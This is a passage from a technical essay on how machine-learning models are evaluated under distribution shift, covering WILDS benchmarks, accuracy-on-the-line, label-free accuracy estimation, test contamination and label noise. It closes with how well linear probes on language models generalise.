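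When there are two lines, the choice of line can determine whether a model falls above or below it. Suppose models trained from scratch follow the invented line above, and pretrained models follow the same line with an offset of −0.5 instead of −0.8. A pretrained model trained with a new method that reaches 80% ID and 66% OOD accuracy is five percentage points above the first line and about two below the second. Comparing it with the second line comes closer to isolating the effect of the method, because the first comparison also includes the effect of pretraining.

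The choice of ID test set matters most for zero-shot models. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on iWildCam, so the cameras in the training set are no more in-distribution for it than the new ones. It scores slightly higher at the new cameras. On a plot of OOD against ID scores, it would therefore be well above any line fitted to models whose scores fall at new cameras, even though it is nearly useless at both sets of cameras.

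Miller and colleagues tested zero-shot prediction more directly by applying ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 and its reproductions. The accuracies of these models fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the reproductions but still below it. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to cause part of the usual drop. The rest is probably because the reproductions are harder for current networks, though people do about equally well on both. Miller and colleagues also cite work in which models lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on, a problem that weight averaging and similar methods address.

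*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) is devoted to such comparisons. One remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID scores, one for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = a_1\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_1) + a_2\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_2) + b$$

CLIP would be tested in distribution on held-out web images, and an ImageNet classifier on held-out ImageNet images. A low ImageNet score that only reflects CLIP's different training data would then no longer count in CLIP's favour. This is hard to do in practice because developers who download a pretrained network rarely have a held-out sample of its pretraining data.

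### When the better ID model is worse OOD

Nothing guarantees that the line slopes upwards. In the invented camera-trap example from the first section, the background rule is right 90% of the time at the known cameras, and the shape rule 85% of the time everywhere. Suppose some models go by the background for a share of the photographs and by shape for the rest. At a new meadow camera, the background rule is right as often as the animal is a deer:

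| Share judged by background | Known cameras | New meadow, 20% deer | New meadow, 88% deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 87.5% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| All | 90% | 20% | 88% |

In the meadow with few deer, each gain in in-distribution accuracy comes with a much larger loss in out-of-distribution accuracy. The two accuracies rise together in the meadow with many deer, even though the models that do best there don't use the animal to make their predictions.

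Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for such patterns by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on many datasets. They found that OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on only some of them. On others, models with the same ID accuracy differed widely OOD, all models did badly OOD, or there was no clear trend. But they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

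Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, most clearly on Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the WILDS team had trained with different seeds, froze the featurisers and retrained only the heads. Retraining each featuriser's head with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, gave 1,000 models. For nearly every featuriser, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed, though the ID differences were small.

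To cover a wider range, they also trained heads in sets of 24 with a penalty that pushes them to use different features. For heads $g_i$ on the features $h$ of each training image, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The penalty is large when two heads respond to the same changes in the features, so it pushes the heads to differ. Among these more varied heads, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the models with the best OOD accuracy did not have the highest ID accuracy.

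Teney and colleagues' other experiments give some evidence that the trade-off also matters in ordinary training, without these deliberately unusual heads. They trained standard networks without the diversity penalty on five more datasets, using ERM, class balancing and similar methods. They found inverse correlations of varying strength on four, including Waterbirds and a research-paper classification task with a shift over time.

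Wrong labels can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to reverse it, and proves a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier in this case. A model can fit a wrong label by using an irrelevant detail of the example, and that detail may cause errors when the data shift. Noise does not always have this effect, since iWildCam has noisy labels, yet the OOD accuracy of pretrained models on it still rises linearly with their in-distribution accuracy.

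### How ID selection hides the trade-off

Suppose a researcher trains many camera-trap models and keeps the one with the best in-distribution accuracy from each run. Every model in the plot then relies heavily on the background. The plot leaves out the models that would have done well in a meadow with few deer, so it shows no trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

Teney and colleagues took their Camelyon17 results, kept only the ordinary heads trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten featurisers together. The inverse pattern disappeared, leaving the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, in which models have similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Large differences between featurisers had hidden the smaller pattern within each one. Adding more architectures may not help, because different networks often learn to rely on similar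 features.

The WILDS team's model selection results for Camelyon17, described earlier, are also consistent with a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Models chosen using ID data were more accurate at the training hospitals and less accurate at the test hospital than models chosen using OOD data, though the difference at the test hospital may be due to chance.

Miller and colleagues say that choosing models by ID accuracy is enough if ID and OOD accuracy reliably follow a line under the relevant shifts, but they reject the conclusion that researchers should only improve ID accuracy. ID selection is therefore reasonable on FMoW. For a new dataset, saving checkpoints throughout training and plotting each run separately is worthwhile before relying on ID scores, though this requires some labelled OOD data.

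### Does a line mean that the benchmark is too easy on spurious features?

Salaudeen and colleagues use the finding to criticise the benchmarks. A spurious feature should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. If models with higher ID accuracy are also reliably better OOD, relying on spurious features probably does not lower OOD accuracy on that benchmark, and a method designed to remove them would not raise it. They call such a benchmark misspecified for testing these methods.

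They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In the camera example, a new meadow camera exposes the background rule only if fewer than 85% of its animals are deer, because the shape rule then does better. The correlation between meadow and deer has to become less reliable than shape, but it doesn't have to reverse. In the meadow with 88% deer, the correlation is weaker than in training, yet a model that used it would still score higher on the benchmark than one that used shape.

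Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical dataset in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on any test set where treated patients are as common as in the training data, but may miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A useful test set would have to include enough untreated patients to reveal this failure.

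Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. Judged by this criterion, the evidence on four WILDS datasets is as follows:

| Dataset | Relation between ID and OOD scores | Suitable for testing spurious features? |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | precise rising line | probably not |
| iWildCam | rising line for pretrained networks, loose otherwise | doubtful |
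| Camelyon17 | no precise line, and sometimes inverse | the best candidate |
| CivilComments | rises over the whole test set, falls on a large part of it | only if scored on the right subsets |

A well-specified benchmark has no linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but the trend can also be absent from a badly specified one, because label noise or a test set with few independent slides can scatter the scores. Stanford HAI's article recommends benchmarks without a linear trend. For Camelyon17, the stain experiments described earlier are better evidence of a harmful spurious feature than the lack of a linear trend.

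iWildCam raises a harder objection. Gao and colleagues' pasted backgrounds suggest that ordinary models do rely on the background in a harmful way, even though they lie near a line. If all the baseline models rely on it to a similar extent, their scores can still line up, and a method that reduces the reliance will appear above them. A line therefore shows how the tested models compare, and is weaker evidence about models that nobody has trained yet.

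A benchmark can also be misspecified for spurious features and still be useful. FMoW measures whether a model stays accurate in later years and in the worst region, and the drop in accuracy there is large. A developer who needs better accuracy under those conditions can use FMoW whatever causes the drop.

### Inverse correlations within a test set

Another reply is that a correlation which still holds over a whole realistic test set should not count as spurious. In a later paper with other co-authors, Salaudeen and colleagues answer that an average can conceal harm to part of the population. Their method, OODSelect, looks for that part:

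1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models and record which OOD examples each one classifies correctly.
2. Choose a subset size, and search for the examples on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is lowest.
3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

| Test data | OOD examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
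| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |

The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so OODSelect is not simply finding hard examples. On the X-rays, the result also held for families of networks not used in the search, though the correlation changed in strength.

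The Camelyon17 rows describe two hospitals other than the official test hospital, whose 85,054 patches match neither. The paper also counts any correlation above 0.3 (an $R^2$ of only 0.09) as accuracy on the line, which is far looser than Miller and colleagues' fits. This helps explain how one paper can report a line on Camelyon17 and another can report none.

It is also hard to say what the subsets have in common. In the patient records for the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions was more common in the subset (68% against 61%). For other datasets, language models generated inconsistent descriptions. Label errors could explain some of the examples, because in a two-class task a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often, but they are unlikely to explain 40% of a hospital's patches. The subsets are good evidence that higher ID accuracy can hurt performance on part of a test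 set, but they do not identify the feature responsible.

### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector usually has plenty of its own slides but no labels for them. If models' OOD accuracy follows a line when plotted against their in-distribution accuracy, that line can sometimes be estimated without OOD labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer in and out of distribution, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement usually does too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

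Suppose one pair of models agrees on 70% of ID examples and 49.1% of OOD examples, and another pair on 90% and 76.5%. On the logit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an offset of about −0.8. A model with 80% ID accuracy should then have about 61% OOD accuracy. In practice one would use many pairs, and the estimate would be unreliable if the line fit them poorly. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the relation is universal.

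Agreement between models is misleading when they share a mistake. In the meadow where 20% of the photographs show deer, two models that both use the background rule will agree on every photograph and be wrong on 80% of them.

Other methods estimate OOD accuracy from a model's confidence. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled ID data to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. The share of OOD examples above the same threshold is the estimate of OOD accuracy. The method fails if the shift makes the model wrong without making it less confident, which tends to happen with spurious features.

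*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets, six of them from WILDS, using 1,444 trained models. It measures how well each method's predictions match the models' true ranking. For each of the four WILDS image datasets, the benchmark has 90 models covering 30 architectures, all starting from ImageNet weights.

Most methods ranked models well on synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur, but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly tested them on synthetic corruptions, which made them look more reliable than they are. Yu and colleagues link the failures on subpopulation shifts to spurious correlations. Success on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a method's estimates will be accurate for a new hospital or camera.

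*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a trained model's accuracy by combining its predictions with those of zero-shot CLIP and measuring how closely the trained model agrees with the combination. The combination gives more weight to whichever model is more confident on each image. Over 18 test sets, the average error of the estimated accuracy was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method.

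That improvement is small, and CLIP is a weak reference on WILDS because its zero-shot scores there are low. An average error of six or seven points is also larger than most of the differences between methods in the previous sections. A developer could use such an estimate to detect that a model has collapsed, but not to choose between two good models.

Labelling a small random sample is usually the better option when possible. With 400 independent examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is two percentage points. For a hospital, the sample should come from as many patients as possible.

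## What a WILDS score does not show

A WILDS test score measures how well a model did on one fixed set of shifted examples. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how the model would do at a hospital whose slides nobody has collected yet. The gap between what the score measures and what readers want to know has grown since 2021, mainly because featurisers are now pretrained on web-scale data.

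### Test domains that pretraining has already covered

A domain-generalisation split keeps the test domains out of the labelled training data, but a network's pretraining data may include images or text from those domains.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this problem in the DomainBed datasets, where most methods start from a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They compared linear probing, which relies mostly on the pretrained features, with full fine-tuning, which draws more on the training domains. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% accuracy on unseen styles and full fine-tuning averaged 65.5%.

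They also measured how much each test domain resembles ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is smaller when the sets are similar. The last column gives the accuracy of linear probing relative to that of full fine-tuning.

| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | +5.4% |
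| OfficeHome, art | 62 | +4.7% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | +5.1% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | −1.7% |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | −16.7% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | −33.1% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | −40.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that pretrained weights leak information about the test domains. Feature distortion, described earlier, is an alternative explanation, since fine-tuning can damage good features whether or not pretraining covered the test domain, and features are usually best on images like those used in pretraining. Under either explanation, a high score on a domain that resembles ImageNet depends heavily on the starting weights and may be a poor measure of what the model learnt from the training domains.

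The proposed remedy is to start from random or self-supervised weights. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, linear probing on OfficeHome dropped to 43.4% and full fine-tuning to 57.3%, so linear probing lost its advantage. I would not treat that as proof that the leak has gone, since weaker features would have the same effect. Self-supervised pretraining also still uses the photographs, though without their labels.

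CLIP raises the same question on a larger scale. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Of the 50,889 drawings in the test set ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 18 had one in ImageNet's training set.

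The team then removed about 8.3 million web images that resembled the test drawings more closely than ImageNet's training images do, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

But removing near-copies of the test drawings leaves millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and the like. A version of the collection from which the 2023 study had removed near-copies of six test sets still contained at least 11 million renditions. The 2024 study trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested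 it on benchmarks from which stray images of the wrong style had been removed:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions. The relative drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million images. The two studies share a first author, and the second disputes the first's conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from more general features, but their measurements are compatible. CLIP does not need a particular drawing in its training data to classify it, but it does much better when the data includes many drawings.

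When CLIP was fine-tuned, methods such as weight averaging gained most on the shifted versions of ImageNet, some of which consist of renditions. Part of that gain probably comes from retaining styles that CLIP had already trained on, which is useful but is not generalisation to an unseen domain.

### How exposed each WILDS dataset is

The 2023 CLIP study left out iWildCam and FMoW because a small CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on them was only 7.45% and 12.96%. Scores that low make it unlikely that CLIP has memorised the answers, but it could still have seen camera-trap or satellite pictures and learnt better features from them.

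The risk depends on whether the test inputs are public and whether the labels appear next to them. The table below is a judgement about what a model could have seen, and does not show that any particular model trained on the data.

| Dataset | Test inputs in pretraining? | Labels alongside them? |
|---|---|---|
| Py150 | likely for code models, since the files are on GitHub | yes, the next token is the label |
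| Amazon | likely for large language models | often, since product pages show the stars beside the review |
| CivilComments | likely for large language models | only in the released dataset |
| FMoW | possible, especially for satellite models | in separate files |
| iWildCam | possible, since the pictures are in a public archive | in separate files |
| Camelyon17 | possible for pathology models | in the pathologists' annotations |
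| PovertyMap | likely for models trained on Landsat images | in household surveys |
| OGB-MolPCBA | likely for chemistry models | possibly, in public databases of test results |
| RxRx1, GlobalWheat | unlikely except for specialist models | in separate files |

Py150 is the WILDS dataset most affected when test data appears in pretraining data, because a model trained on a test file has also been trained on every answer in it. A researcher can check for this by also scoring the model on repositories created after its training data ends. If it scores much higher on the official test set than on equally difficult new code, memorisation is the likely reason.

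Overlap between the pretraining data and the test domain is much less of a problem for the default WILDS networks. Comparing two training methods that start from the same weights removes only part of the problem. If the featuriser was pretrained on data from the test domain, a method that changes the featuriser less has an advantage that it would not have on a new domain.

### Too few test domains

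Camelyon17 has one test hospital. Suppose that a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The average over $D$ randomly chosen hospitals then has a standard error of

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{D}}$$

With only one test hospital ($D = 1$), we cannot estimate $\tau$ from the test set, and more seeds or patches from that hospital would not change this. Adding the validation hospital hardly helps. ERM scored 84.9% there and 70.3% at the test hospital. Even if both hospitals had been drawn at random, which the test hospital was not, the 95% interval for the average over all hospitals would be 77.6% plus or minus 93 points, which covers every possible accuracy.

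FMoW has thousands of test locations but only one later period, so it can't show whether accuracy would fall by the same amount over the next few years.

iWildCam is in a better position. If accuracy varied between cameras with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over its 48 test cameras, counting each camera equally, would have a standard error of 2.9 points. But all the pictures come from the Wildlife Conservation Society, so the score estimates performance at another of its cameras, which may differ from those of a national park that uses other equipment and other labelling habits.

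An obvious improvement for Camelyon17 is to use each of the five hospitals in turn as the test hospital, as PovertyMap does with groups of countries. This takes five times the compute and the results would not be comparable with the leaderboard, but it would show whether a method helps at most hospitals or only at the one with the unusual stain. Five hospitals is still a small sample, and slides from dozens of centres would be a more convincing test of a pathology featuriser, whose features may encode the hospital.

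### Years of reuse

The test sets have been public since 2020 or 2021, and many papers have reported scores on them, so the best published result will be partly due to luck even if every researcher follows the rules. Suppose 50 teams test methods that are exactly as good as ERM on Camelyon17, with ten seeds each. The highest of the 50 averages will be about 4.5 points above the true value. On iWildCam, with three seeds each, the gap will be about 1.7 points.

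Researchers can also adapt to a test set unintentionally by building on ideas that scored well on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory because a domain no longer counts as unseen once researchers have evaluated on it.

Picking hyperparameters by their test accuracy is a blatant way to overfit to the test set, and Yu and colleagues measured how much it raises scores. Across four groups of test domains from two datasets, it raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When the same hyperparameters had to be used for all three domains in a group, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. Testing on several domains therefore gives some protection against this overfitting, as well as a better estimate of performance.

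The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section are also reassuring. After researchers had used that test set for years, models that did better on it still did better on a newly collected one, almost without exception. I'm less confident that the same holds for Camelyon17, because its test set comes from ten slides, while CIFAR-10 has thousands of separate test images.

A fresh test set would answer the question for iWildCam, and making one should be feasible. Sagawa and colleagues had labels for 710,668 pictures from cameras outside the official splits. Someone could rescore published models on a sample of these pictures, leaving out any model trained on them.

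### Labels that limit the score

Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score. Suppose a rare species has ten test photographs in iWildCam, and three of them are empty frames that an ecologist labelled along with the rest of the burst. A perfect model finds the animal in seven and correctly calls the other three empty. Its F1 for that species is

$$\frac{2 \times 7}{2 \times 7 + 0 + 3} = 82\%$$

A worse model could score higher, reaching 100%, if it repeated the ecologist's mistake and gave every frame in a burst the same label. The WILDS team notes that combining predictions across a burst can improve performance, and some of that improvement may come from matching mistaken labels.

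The team expects the noise to be equally present at familiar and new cameras, so it probably doesn't explain much of the gap between them. But it makes the absolute score hard to interpret. The best macro F1 reported in earlier sections is about 53, and we can't tell from that how many of the remaining 47 points a better model could gain.

Raters often disagree about whether a comment in CivilComments is toxic. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic, and a panel of eleven decides by majority. The panel will call it non-toxic about a quarter of the time, so no model can be right on such comments more than about 75% of the time on average. If borderline cases are more common for some identities, the group with the worst score may be the one whose comments raters agree on least, rather than the one the model treats worst.

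Relabelling a random sample would help estimate the ceiling that label errors put on a score. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did something similar for CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three large language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and their vote disagreed with the official label on 25%. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' own errors. Both figures are larger than most gains reported in papers on distribution shift.

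### Shifts that are not in the benchmark

Every WILDS test set was fixed before anyone trained a model for it, but a deployed model can change the data it later receives. If a moderation system removes comments that contain certain words, people who want to insult each other will spell those words differently. WILDS excludes such feedback loops, along with fraud, malware and other adversarial settings, where someone is looking for inputs the model gets wrong.

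iWildCam also does not test models on new classes, because the team that built it removed any test picture whose species did not appear in the training set. A real camera in a new region will photograph some species the model has never seen, and an ordinary classifier will always mislabel them. If 5% of pictures show such species, a model that is 72% accurate on known species will be 68% accurate overall. Its user may also record species that do not live in the region.

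Label definitions can also change. When hospitals revise their diagnostic criteria, the same scan should get a different label. The WILDS team considered such medical data and noted that it may give a model no way to anticipate the change, in which case it would not meet the condition of potential leverage. iWildCam's label definitions changed slightly when the 2021 competition dropped the class "unknown" and altered some others. The team updated the WILDS labels to match, but a model already running in a nature reserve would have needed retraining.

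These omissions are reasonable for a benchmark with fixed files, and other benchmarks address several of them. Because of them, a high WILDS score is no evidence that a model can recognise an unfamiliar species as unfamiliar, or that it will withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

### Does the score predict performance in use?

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in a *PLOS Biology* Perspective article, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a vision model will perform in practice. A score carries over only if the test data vary in the same ways as the data the model will be used on. In camera-trap images, the animal's distance and angle, the background and the other species present can combine in so many ways that no test set covers them all.

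The most striking case is a network trained on over three million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. This is a strong reason not to rely on in-distribution scores, and a reason to use benchmarks like WILDS, whose official camera-trap scores come from new cameras. The result shows that even 18 studies may not provide enough variety for training, but it doesn't show that WILDS scores are misleading.

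The article also describes work on estimating the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best machine-vision scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked their results by hand. In a comparison on six medical imaging datasets, methods with better out-of-distribution performance in testing were no better at detecting their own errors on familiar data.

This can happen when the user needs a different quantity from the one the metric measures. Suppose an ecologist wants to know how many of a camera's photographs show a lynx, and the true number is 100.

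| | Lynxes found | False alarms | F1 | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 88.9% | 80 |
| Model B | 75 | 25 | 75.0% | 100 |

Model A has the better F1, but model B gives the more accurate count. Model B's errors cancel only by luck, and at a camera that photographs more deer, it would mistake more of them for lynxes and overcount. The ecologist could correct model A's count if the share of lynxes it misses were known and stable. To choose between the models, the ecologist needs labelled pictures from the place where the model will run, and macro F1 measured on another continent is a weak substitute for them.

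O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further and suggest that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow uses. Their examples don't establish that, because the article reviews only a handful of cases without new experiments, and one of them concerns images altered to fool the model, which is a separate problem from moving to a new site. They also cite no trial in which somebody ran models with known WILDS scores at new sites and compared the two rankings. Such a trial would be the most useful evidence on this question. Five published iWildCam models and a few hundred labelled pictures from each of 20 new cameras would be a good start.

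For now, a WILDS score is better for comparing models than for predicting how accurate they will be. The size of the performance drop is especially unsafe to generalise to other data, because the WILDS team selected datasets with large drops. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that authors publish their test images, state the conditions under which a model should work, and link to an online tool where readers can run the model on their own labelled data. This advice is easy to follow, and users who test a model this way learn more about how it performs at their own site than they would from a leaderboard.

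### Probes on language models

A large language model can also serve as a frozen featuriser. For each token of a text, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a linear classifier on these activations to predict, for example, whether a request is harmful. This is the same procedure as linear probing on images.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, and tested eight of them on shifted text. Depending on the task, they translated the prompts, changed the names or used harder examples. They compared ordinary logistic regression on the activations with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SAE-FT uses to break features into recognisable concepts. The ordinary probes generally did better, although such concepts might be expected to survive a shift better than raw activations.

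One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single concept in the autoencoder did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On prompts translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the concept did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing concepts that looked spurious raised AUC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. In these cases the main problem was that the relevant feature did not carry over, as can also happen with a blurred animal at a new camera.

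Spurious features turn up in text. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one concept learned by an autoencoder separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw in the dataset with ordinary logistic regression, so finding it didn't require the autoencoder.

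In a larger test, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using training data that differed from the test data by increasing degrees. The scores below are for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 is chance. The method in the last column needs no training and uses only the probability the model gives its own answer.

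| Probe's training data | Small network on middle-layer activations | Two-layer attention probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

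The two probes perform equally well in distribution but very differently under shift, much like the Camelyon17 models that could not be distinguished by validation accuracy. Neither probe in the table is linear, but linear probes that Stacey and colleagues fitted separately to each dataset still worked well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. Deep feature reweighting makes use of a similar situation in images.

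In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe fitted once and then frozen kept its advantage over the model's own confidence, averaging 0.10, in all six models tested and under each of three shifts. The shifts were mild, however, and all within one task: new vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of interference. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with several turns, which are common in real use.

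The parallel with image featurisers holds for training a head. High in-distribution accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, a head can pick up accidental cues, and every comparison should include an untrained baseline.

The analogy between image networks and language models is weaker in other respects. An image network normally supplies one feature vector per picture, while a language model supplies one for each token at each layer, so there are more choices that can go wrong. Stacey and colleagues found that middle layers generalised better than the last one, and that combining tokens worked better than using a single token. These choices often made little difference on in-distribution data. Many people also prompt language models instead of training a head. There is then no labelled training set to define which domains are new, and the pretraining text may have covered any of them.

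Developers also replace language models often, which shifts the features even when the texts stay the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the original set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

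The loss can be so small because the old probe still captures most of the separation between the classes. If the two classes are three standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in every direction, the AUC is 0.983. After a rotation of 35 degrees, the old probe captures $\cos 35° = 82\%$ of the separation, and the AUC is 0.959. WILDS does not test this kind of change, since it keeps the featuriser fixed and changes the data. A probe that still works after the model is updated may fail on a new kind of conversation.

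Research on probes has also lacked a shared benchmark. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on probes of this kind and found that no two used the same combination of shifted datasets. They released their training and test splits as a software library, ProbeDrift, so other researchers can test new probes on the same shifts.
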